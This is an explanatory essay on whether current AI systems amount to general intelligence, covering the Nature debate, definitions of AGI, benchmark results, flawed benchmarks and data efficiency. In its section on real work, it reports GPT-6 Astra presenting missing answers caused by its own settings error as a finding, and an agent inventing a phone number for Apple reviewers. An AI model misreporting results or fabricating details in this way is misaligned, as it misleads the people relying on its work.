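### The quarrel in *Nature*

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that human-level general intelligence already existed. They informally define a general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and they reject requirements they consider unfair. They argue that a machine doesn't have to be perfect or master every subject, since no person meets either standard. It also doesn't have to work like a brain or surpass people.

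Chen and colleagues divide their evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California. The lowest is the Turing test, which a machine passes if people take it for human in a typed conversation. In 2025 judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. The second tier, expert level, includes winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues said that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that hardly any human reaches the third.

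The tiers rest on an argument about fairness: we credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, so we should judge machines the same way. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, includes several replies to critics from supporters of this argument. To the objection that language models have no body, they reply that Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not reduce his intelligence. Language models also set no goals of their own, but supporters point out that the Oracle of Delphi only answered when asked. Finally, language models need far more examples than a child does, and supporters reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year. This last reply depends on rejecting Chollet's definition, which would count the faster learner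 as more intelligent. No experiment can settle that disagreement, because both sides accept that the two masters play equally well and differ only on whether learning speed is part of intelligence.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, answered with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in *Nature* and then at greater length. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* makes two main charges. The first is that Chen and colleagues have redefined AGI. The term used to mean robust competence in unfamiliar situations, as in Legg and Hutter, and success in tests is weak evidence of that because developers can train for the tests. The second is that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons have learned to sort photographs by whether they show people, including pictures they had never seen, and nobody credits them with abstract thought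 for it. In an experiment on judging news outlets, language models often gave the same ratings as human evaluators, but they also gave confident answers when the evidence was thin or contradictory, while the humans hedged or declined to judge.

Critics are partly right that general intelligence has been redefined. Even a list of hard exams covers only a tiny part of the range of environments in Legg and Hutter's definition. But that definition doesn't restrict how an agent works internally, so critics who treat it as the original standard can't fault a machine for reaching the right answer by the wrong process. The point about process is stronger as a testable prediction. A system that gets its answers in an unusual way will probably go wrong when conditions change. In the news experiment, the system's confidence did go visibly wrong.

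Some of their other evidence is out of date or only partly measures what AI can do. They describe AI's successes in research mathematics as isolated results that mostly recombined known techniques, but Mowshowitz has since reported that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. They also cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, but that figure also depends on how fast businesses adopt the technology.

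Philosophers in the *Daily Nous* discussion raised further objections to Chen and colleagues. Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough table of questions and answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He said that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we should use everything we know about where the behaviour came from, and that it isn't prejudice to consider that engineers built the machine to produce it. This is a good argument about the word "intelligent", but it matters less to the warnings about superintelligence, because a machine that can outplan its makers is a problem for them whether or not it counts as intelligent.

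Daniel Story's objection is stronger. Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but when somebody points to a human ability that the machine lacks, such as controlling a body, they call that human-centred bias. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly criticises them for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. Chen and colleagues establish that AI performs at expert level over a wide range of subjects, which is a great deal but falls short of the "almost all cognitive tasks" in their initial definition.

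Mollick uses the phrase "jagged AGI" to describe the same facts without choosing a side. A jagged system does better than experts at some tasks and worse than ordinary people at others that look no harder. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering all 35 major works on the syllabus, which he thinks would have taken people months. Neither he nor the other AI systems he used for checking found a major error. But the first version was so dull that he called it "a brutal slog", and the model had not detected the problem. Mollick says he sometimes can't tell whether such a lapse is a weakness in the AI, a difference of taste or a fault in his instructions.

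### Are people general?

All of this assumes that humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues mention the opposite view but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, adopt it. They argue that evolution equipped us for the tasks our survival depended on, such as walking, seeing and planning, and that we mistake this range of abilities for general intelligence because we can't perceive what lies outside it. Magnus Carlsen, for example, may be the best human chess player ever, but he plays poorly compared with an ordinary chess program.

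Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes. One separates systems that can already *do* a task from systems that can *learn* to do it. The other is scope, which may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Legg and Hutter's definition covers anything at all, which Goldfeder and colleagues call unachievable with finite resources, partly because of a theorem that no single method is best for every problem. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition covers what humans can do, and OpenAI's covers the economically valuable part of that. Goldfeder and colleagues regard these human-based definitions as inconsistent, because humans are specialised animals and a system that only has to match them isn't general.

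Their replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform humans at any task we can do and can also learn useful tasks beyond us. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They don't define "useful", which is awkward because what the system has to learn depends on it.

The best-known reply came in December 2025, before the paper, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means performing well in every computable environment, which no human does. Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he considers brains "extremely general" in that sense. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time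 and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both sides have a point, but they are talking about different things. Hassabis is right that losing at chess doesn't show that Carlsen's mind is narrow, because he could have taken up law or carpentry instead. But "given enough time, memory and data" is a very generous condition, because with unlimited memory and the right program, even the chip in a washing machine could compute anything computable. People stand out because they can learn so many things within one lifetime without anyone writing the program, and this ability is a matter of degree.

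The paper recommends building specialized systems because a system that folds proteins shouldn't also have to fold laundry. Fable 5.2 is a general model, yet it beat most purpose-built robot controllers in a simulated test with a two-armed robot, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted by Mowshowitz. The best specialized controller may still be better, but generality evidently reduces performance less than the paper suggests.

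Sceptics should be careful about using this argument. If humans are specialised, then "AGI" is a badly chosen name, but we can't conclude anything from that about how capable machines will become. Bostrom's superintelligence only has to exceed humans. A system that could quickly learn to beat people at every human task would be at least as worrying as AGI in any of the five senses, and Goldfeder and colleagues propose such a system as the goal.

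### Who moves the goalposts?

Enthusiasts and sceptics accuse each other of changing the standard for general intelligence. There are examples of sceptics demanding something new once a machine met their old demand, and of enthusiasts lowering the standard until the latest product met it.

In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people are paid to do. In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema, that the key property of generality had "already been achieved". The models of that time could do few paid jobs unaided, and Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4, one of the best of them, 27 points out of 100. The claim is reasonable if generality means breadth alone, but it then leaves out level of performance, which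 Nilsson's standard certainly included.

Marcus, a sceptic, joined others in endorsing the standard of the well-educated adult in October 2025. A few months later, he and two colleagues played down AI's proofs of open mathematical problems, partly because the proofs didn't show "genuinely novel" problem-solving strategies. Hardly any well-educated adult has ever produced such a strategy. But the three were rebutting other people's use of the proofs as evidence of general intelligence, and didn't list originality as a requirement.

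Marcus was already calling for something better than the Turing test in 2016, nine years before the GPT-4.5 result, so he can hardly have changed his standard in response to it. Chollet has replaced his tests as systems improved, but he has kept the definition of intelligence he published in 2019, and testing the same ability in a new way doesn't move the goalposts. Much of the dispute comes from treating each camp as one person. When a system passes one sceptic's test and another sceptic mentions a different test, it looks as if the same person has changed the standard.

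People can also apply the same label to systems of very different ability. In April 2025, Mollick called o3 and Gemini 2.5 a form of "jagged AGI", in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, and a year and a half later he used the same phrase for the far stronger Fable 5.2. The phrase describes the unevenness of a system's abilities well, but it doesn't indicate how strong they are.

### What survives every definition

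Fable 5.2 is not narrow AI by any of these definitions. Deep Blue fails all of them, while Fable 5.2 fails only some, and by margins that people can reasonably argue about. Sceptics are therefore mistaken to call today's best systems specialists with good marketing.

None of the five also shows that Fable 5.2 matches people across the whole range of what they do. Even Chen and colleagues, who would call it generally intelligent, accept that such models don't set their own goals and need far more examples than a child does to learn. "Not yet" is still a defensible answer if it comes with a stated definition of general intelligence, but "nowhere near" is much harder to defend.

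Whether a system counts as AGI matters less to how dangerous it is than either side tends to assume. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that does all of AI research without human help and one that can mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a power grid. Premises 3 and 5 of the warning argument depend on abilities like these. A model could be capable of such a cyberattack and still not be AGI on their scale, because it couldn't remember what it was told the day before.

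## What can the best systems do, and where do they still fail?

The best AI systems do some kinds of work far better than others. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the most famous conjecture in mathematics. That same month, Fable 5.2 could not do a research institute's everyday work well enough for the institute to accept it.

### Proofs that nobody had written before

The conjecture is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns how prime numbers become rarer as one counts higher. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number. For a million, it gives about 78,628, while the true count is 78,498, an error of about 130. If the hypothesis is true, this error stays within a known limit for every number, and at a million that limit is about 550.

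On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, as Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted every step. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he guided the work, which began in an easier setting and then moved to one that offered a chance of combining two ideas. He says a crucial suggestion late in the argument came from Claude. The proof is therefore better evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than of what the model can do alone.

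In two other results of the season, a model found the main argument itself. One concerns two standard computing problems. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the usual method takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the list's length. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of points. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower these exponents, 2 and 3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproves that assumption by lowering them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, that would save about 1 per cent of the work, ignoring overheads, so software won't run noticeably faster. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and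 Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

The other result settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every transformation of a certain kind, on a space with infinitely many dimensions, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, as a turning globe keeps its axis in place. A five-page paper that Anthropic posted on 2 December, signed by Claude, constructs a transformation that keeps no such part, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). A formal version passed the proof checkers.

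Nobody can have trained a model on the answers to these problems, because none had been published. In an ordinary exam, a model may do well by reproducing solutions from its training data, and an examiner may be unable to tell whether it worked them out. While a problem is open, the training data contain at most partial results and failed attempts. A proof that only looks convincing would not pass in Lean, which accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results, as Yates explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026).

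That reasoning could fail in two ways. First, the theorem in the file might be an easier statement than the classical conjecture, which is why Yates wanted experts to compare them. On 21 November, the organisations that support Lean and its main library endorsed the file as a proof of the classical conjecture. Second, somebody might have already solved the problem privately. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians his work on a rival proof, written without AI. They are still working through the 900-page draft. Even if some of Masullo's ideas had reached Claude, there was no 17-million-line formal proof for it to copy.

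Sceptics can still ask how original the proofs are. Marcus and his two co-authors had complained earlier in the year that AI's successes in mathematics mostly recombined known techniques, and the Riemann proof can't yet settle the question because hardly anyone can read it. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that his colleagues prize such problems because they are fairly sure that solving one requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If they are right, the 17 million lines contain something new that mathematicians have yet to find.

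Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams takes that reading seriously but also suggests that the kind of intelligence that proves theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. In that case, a model could solve the hardest problems on record and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof fits both readings, but it doesn't fit the idea that language models can only repeat what people have already written.

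### Puzzles without instructions

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests come closer to measuring how a system handles unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-2, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply that rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games with no stated rules or goal, so the player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning.

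The best models scored very poorly on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 when the tests were new. *ARC-AGI-2*, by Chollet and colleagues (2025), reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on the first of these in May 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every environment in the second when it came out in March 2026, while no leading model reached 1 per cent.

| Test | Date | System | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
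|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models | under 1% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The two set-ups differ in the "harness", the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The adapted harness particularly suits OpenAI's models. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports ARC Prize's November figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and also gives the score for Fable 5.2.

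OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the 99.9 per cent score. Constantin (2026) objects in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. This is fair to a point, because the same model scored 37 points lower in the standard harness, and a claim about the model's own intelligence should rest on the lower score. The objection matters less to the question of what AI can do, since everyone who uses a model uses it inside some harness. Even the score in the standard harness rose from under 1 per cent to 79 per cent in eight months.

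GPT-6 Astra also seems to play the games sensibly. In one environment it kept compact notes on the current level, the position of a hub, the lengths of the mechanisms and what each control did. ARC Prize called these notes the most precise symbolic model of a new environment it had seen, in a post quoted in Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind, was pleased, and said the key question was how robust the ability is. He also denied that success on the test proves AGI, despite the test's name.

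The annual ARC contest gives him some support. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. Chen and the other contestants built their systems to win this contest, and nobody expects those systems to draft letters too. As with chess, a specialist system can do well at a task people had hoped would require general intelligence. A language model's result is better evidence of general intelligence, because the same weights also do everything else the model does.

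### One number for everything

Epoch AI, the institute that rejected Fable 5.2's work, also produces the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 a week later. Epoch had put the pace since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals roughly four months of progress. Bogaart and colleagues say this is above the trend but caution that it's only one data point.

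An average like this doesn't show how uneven a system's abilities are. GPT-6 Astra led the index when it came out, with a preliminary score of 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. It scored 170 on the mathematical benchmarks but only 164 on software engineering, where the older Fable 5.1 scored 167. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, in fields from chip design to law, but was bad at software engineering, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026).

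Those differences are modest, and a company choosing a model could work around them. A bigger difference appears only when people give the models work that isn't structured like a benchmark.

### A job at a research institute

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether six leading models could do its staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Researchers gave the models 11 realistic tasks from the institute's work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help. Staff then graded the results against the criteria they would apply to a colleague.

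The two top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easy criteria and missed the hard ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

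In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget (the amount of text a model may produce) too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. A careful researcher would have suspected the settings, but GPT-6 Astra reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

The other failure was a matter of taste. Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and had plenty of examples of the institute's style to follow, but it included so much information that the point was lost. A human designer given the same task produced a clean, simple chart.

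In November, Epoch tested six models again, this time including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the employee standard, although those two lead Epoch's own index. The result supports the sceptical view that a model can do well on benchmarks and still be unable to do a job.

The test is strict, however. The models did not get the feedback and second try that new employees get. Staff set the criteria, and an outsider might care less about the house style. There were only 11 tasks, all from one employer. The institute also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks the models can do makes the test harder than the job as a whole, and the average can stay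 low while models take over more of the work.

A small improvement can take a model from failing most of its attempts at a task to passing most of them. Suppose a task has 20 criteria, and a model meets each one 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 on 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, of its attempts. If it improves to 99 per cent on each, that rises to about 82 per cent, and an employer who used to redo most of the model's work would now accept most of it. Real criteria aren't independent, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, when no model meets a standard, some may be close to it.

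Mollick's experiments with Fable 5.2 found similar failures. He says the unevenness is no longer about simple errors or invented facts, which makes it harder to describe. From a single prompt, the model worked out how to control the lights and joystick of a small keyboard that, as far as he can tell, has no public instructions, and wrote six playable games for it. But its first version of Auden's literature course was joyless, and when he asked for something more beautiful, it made a children's game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of a poem's rhythm and word choice that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. Mollick found that the model detected none of these problems itself but could fix each one within minutes once he pointed it out.

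### Freelance projects and robots

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete 240 real freelance projects, from 23 fields, well enough for a paying client. In early results, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent and GPT-5 scored 1.7 per cent, according to a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues. The comment also reports that 45.6 per cent of the failures were below professional standard and 35.7 per cent were incomplete or malformed.

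Sceptics who still quote the 2.5 per cent are using an out-of-date figure. Mowshowitz singles out Fable 5.2's "large and important gain" on the index, and says this alone establishes that it can handle tasks that were previously impossible. The gain matters because the projects are varied and come from real clients, so a model can't improve much by practising one narrow skill. But even a large gain from a very low start can leave most projects undone, so it doesn't show that an agent could replace a freelancer.

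AI systems have further to go in physical work. Anthropic's launch video, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, shows robots under Fable 5.2's control opening a bottle, sketching a robot and solving a puzzle cube. The model's good score with a two-armed robot came from a simulation. A household robot would have to find the bottle in an unfamiliar kitchen, notice that it was cracked, and avoid the dog, hundreds of times a week without an accident. A video of one successful attempt is little evidence of that kind of reliability. Housework is also the clearest example of an ability that most adults have but none of the text-based scores measure.

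### Why scores can be too high

Landgrebe and Smith think AGI is impossible, so they naturally distrust the scores that seem to show progress toward it. Their reasons deserve attention even if one rejects their main argument.

Contamination is the best-known problem with benchmark scores. Developers train models on much of the public internet, which includes many benchmarks and their answers. In an experiment that Landgrebe and Smith describe, Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to guess it, and some commercial models could. Somebody who knows the subject can give the right answer, but it's hard to give the exact wording of a missing wrong answer without having seen the question. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method detects contamination reliably in all circumstances, so a developer can seldom prove that a good score isn't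 due to contamination.

Benchmarks also contain faulty items. SWE-bench gives a model real bugs from public software projects and runs each project's tests to check the fixes. Companies routinely quoted their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting its scores. Its evaluators had examined 138 problems that a strong model could not solve reliably and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests rejected fixes that worked. The evaluators also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions without looking them up.

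The 59.4 per cent figure covers only the problems OpenAI examined, which were ones that a strong model kept failing. Unfair tests can cause such failures, so the sample is no guide to the rate for the whole set. If the other 362 problems were all sound, that rate would be 82 in 500, or about 16 per cent. It may well be higher, but we can't tell from the audit how much higher. A sample of failures would also miss most problems with the opposite flaw, a test so lax that it accepts a bad repair, because the model would usually have passed those.

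The third difficulty is that companies tune their models to whatever people measure. Landgrebe and Smith invoke Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. When an AI system does the grading, models can score higher by writing longer answers or adding citations, even if the answers are no better.

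Such problems are common. When Epoch reviewed more benchmarks in October, it approved one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others.

One remedy is to test models on material they can't have seen. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro at its release, while comparable ones scored above 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith concede that some of the gap reflects longer and harder tasks. Later models do better on private code but still fail most tasks. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 ranked first in a test on companies' unpublished software, resolving 38.8 per cent of tasks. That benchmark has only ten tasks, so a different selection could have changed the figure considerably.

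Landgrebe and Smith go further and attribute good benchmark results to training data that contain much of the test. This explains some scores, but it fails for the open problems in mathematics and doesn't fit the results on new games well. Epoch's researchers had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game that is nearly ten years old, and then its 2026 sequel, which their training data cover much less. GPT-6 Astra won 17 per cent of its games at the original's hardest setting and 35 per cent at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, which explains the higher rate, but a player that relied on memorised advice should still have done badly.

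### Why scores can be too low

The flawed SWE-bench tests that rejected working repairs made models look worse than they were. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues) gives other reasons why a benchmark may understate what AI can do. An agent may fail a web task only because it runs into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. And because a benchmark has many tasks, evaluators can't afford to spend much on each one. A single attempt to have Claude write a C compiler (a program that translates C code into processor instructions) cost about $20,000. The resulting compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system, which no cheap test would have revealed.

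Kapoor and colleagues recommend giving an agent one long, messy real-world task and studying closely what it does. In their first trial, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, which was the easy part, the agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through the review. It succeeded, but it forgot where the right login details were and made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. One of these errors required a person to step in. The project cost about $1,000. The agent spent only $25 of that on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had approved it.

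Kapoor and colleagues say that a single success doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. Such trials can show that a task has become possible, but repeated tests are needed to find out whether the agent does it dependably. The difference matters to both sides. An employer wants dependable work, while someone worried about misuse may care more about the best result in a hundred attempts, since a criminal can throw away the other ninety-nine.

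### Tasks with an answer that a computer can check

The most impressive results are mostly on verifiable tasks, where somebody can check the outcome quickly and reliably. For example, Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and a game records whether the player finished the level. The failures are concentrated in open-ended tasks, such as choosing an informative experiment or designing a chart that people will understand. Epoch found this pattern in October. In early September, Marcus had written that he expected GPT-6 Astra to do best in verifiable domains and to have many problems with open-ended work in the real world.

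A reliable check makes a weak solver much stronger. Suppose a model finds a correct proof on only 1 per cent of its attempts. If it makes 500 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent, and the checker will pick it out. If the same model designs 500 charts, of which five are excellent, and there is no checker, somebody has to look through them all, or the model has to recognise the good ones, which requires judgement it lacks. Checks also help in training because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, anything precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough to train on. This may explain the whole gap, or the way the models learn may also be to blame.

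This split has exceptions. Models can fail at tasks that require a long chain of decisions, even when the result is easy to check. At the hardest setting of the original Slay the Spire, the best model won 20 per cent of its games, against an estimated 85 per cent for top human players. Models also already do some open-ended work well. Mollick, who grades business plans for a living, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced Fable 5.2's.

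AI shows signs of catching up on open-ended work. In February 2026, it failed every task that the Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave it from his own job. By October, the leading models met about two-thirds of the criteria on a different set of tasks, but the grading also differed, so the comparison is loose. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen too. But Mowshowitz notes that the older and cheaper Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on two benchmarks where a judge assesses the finished work, although Fable 5.2 is stronger on hard technical problems.

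Better evidence would require a fixed set of open-ended tasks, drawn from many employers and kept private, which evaluators give to each new generation of models. They should keep the tasks that models have already mastered, because removing them would hide progress in the average score. Experts should grade the work without knowing whether a person or a model did it. Evaluators should then report the share of work the experts would accept without changes, alongside the same figure for competent people, whose work is also sometimes rejected. If experts accept 80 per cent of people's work, a model that rose from 10 to 60 per cent over two years would be closing the gap, but one that met more of the grading criteria while staying at 10 per cent would not.

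It would also help to count how often a model finds its own mistakes before anyone else does. An employer can tolerate an assistant that sets a budget too low if it then checks why so many answers are missing.

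## Are the remaining gaps built into how these systems learn?

An assistant that fails to check its own results may only need more of the usual training, or it may need a different way of learning. Newport and others have the second possibility in mind when they say that general intelligence will not come from language models. In the usual method, developers train a network to predict text, then train it on problems with checkable answers, and then release it to users with its weights fixed.

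Sceptics object that this method uses far more data than people need, that learning stops when training ends, that errors accumulate over long tasks, and that predicting text never produces a model of the world. Each objection deserves more weight if its supporters can name an observation that would prove it wrong.

### What scaling laws predict

Developers' confidence in the method rests largely on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's size and training data to its loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is low when the model gave a high probability to the fragment that actually came next. The best-known formula comes from the 2022 "Chinchilla" paper by Hoffmann and colleagues:

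loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of weights in the model.
- D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in its training data.
- E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to their experiments.

If β is 0.3, roughly the published value, ten times as much data halves the last term, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase. Returns diminish steeply but predictably, and Sarma and colleagues count this regularity among the informative inputs for forecasting.

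The formula predicts only loss. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) followed a small model, Pythia-160M, through its training. The model's uncertainty about the next token fell from the equivalent of choosing among 63,000 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 50. Its score on a grammar test, where guessing gives 50 per cent, rose from 48 to 74 per cent. Other abilities can lag behind grammar. In *Baby Scale* (2026), models trained on transcripts from young children's homes improved acceptably at grammar as the data grew, but they gained less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on artificial text.

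An ability can also appear with hardly any change in the loss. The answer to a long calculation takes up a few tokens out of hundreds, so a model that starts to get it right improves its average loss only slightly. We therefore can't tell from the curve whether a larger model could run a business, and diminishing returns on loss don't show that useful abilities will stop appearing.

### Millions of words against trillions

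Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears about 200 million tokens by adulthood. GLM-5, a Chinese model released in February 2026, was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, about 140,000 times as many (*CypherTurn*, 2026). Patel thinks the leading models may have been trained on hundreds of trillions, which would bring the ratio close to a million.

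Yarrow Bouchard argues in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) that this gap rules out AGI for a long time, because general intelligence means learning quickly from little experience. Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a program that reached the top league of the computer game StarCraft II after, by Bouchard's count, 60,000 years of play against itself. A professional who played sixteen hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice. Other accounts put AlphaStar's self-play at 13,300 years, which is still nearly 600 times as much as the professional's practice.

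Bouchard also points out that the data for many skills don't exist. Hardly anyone records psychotherapy sessions or closed-door negotiations, so an AI system that needs thousands of times more examples than a human trainee may never get them.

Frank offers the best evidence that children and AI systems differ in more than how much they take in. He modelled the vocabularies of 1,841 children, aged 8 to 36 months, by assuming that a child gets a little closer to saying a word each time they hear it. If every hearing added the same amount, a number in the model called κ (kappa) would equal 1. The children's values averaged between 10.6 and 13.3, depending on the dataset, which suggests that children learn more from each hearing as they get older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. With κ at 11,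 the odds that a child says a particular word rise about 24-fold between 18 and 24 months, compared with a rise of a third if κ were 1.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models, which use a 2019 design, on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children. Their κ stayed around 1, so each new word was as hard to learn as the last. The children's figures rely on parents' reports, and a good statistical fit doesn't reveal the cause. But the result suggests that children learn how to learn, and that ordinary training on a child's supply of language doesn't reproduce this.

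Defenders of current methods often reply that evolution did the early training for us. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold the result. Its 3 billion or so letters, at two bits each, come to about 750 megabytes, while the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. Evolution could still have supplied a good learning procedure and useful drives, such as curiosity, which need much less storage than knowledge does.

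A stronger reply is that people have already learned much of what they need before the test begins. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent sixteen years finding out how objects move. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise a ladder or a monster. People who had finished the original game in under 2 minutes now needed over 20, which suggests that much of their speed had come from knowledge they brought with them.

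In the discussion under the post, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that comparing thirty hours of lessons with a self-driving car's whole training is unfair. But he says a fair comparison would still favour people, because no known general-purpose algorithm could spend eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in thirty hours. If one existed, he argues, the car companies would have used it. The post's author replies that a car's computer is too small for the large models that learn most efficiently, but concedes that some algorithmic ideas are missing.

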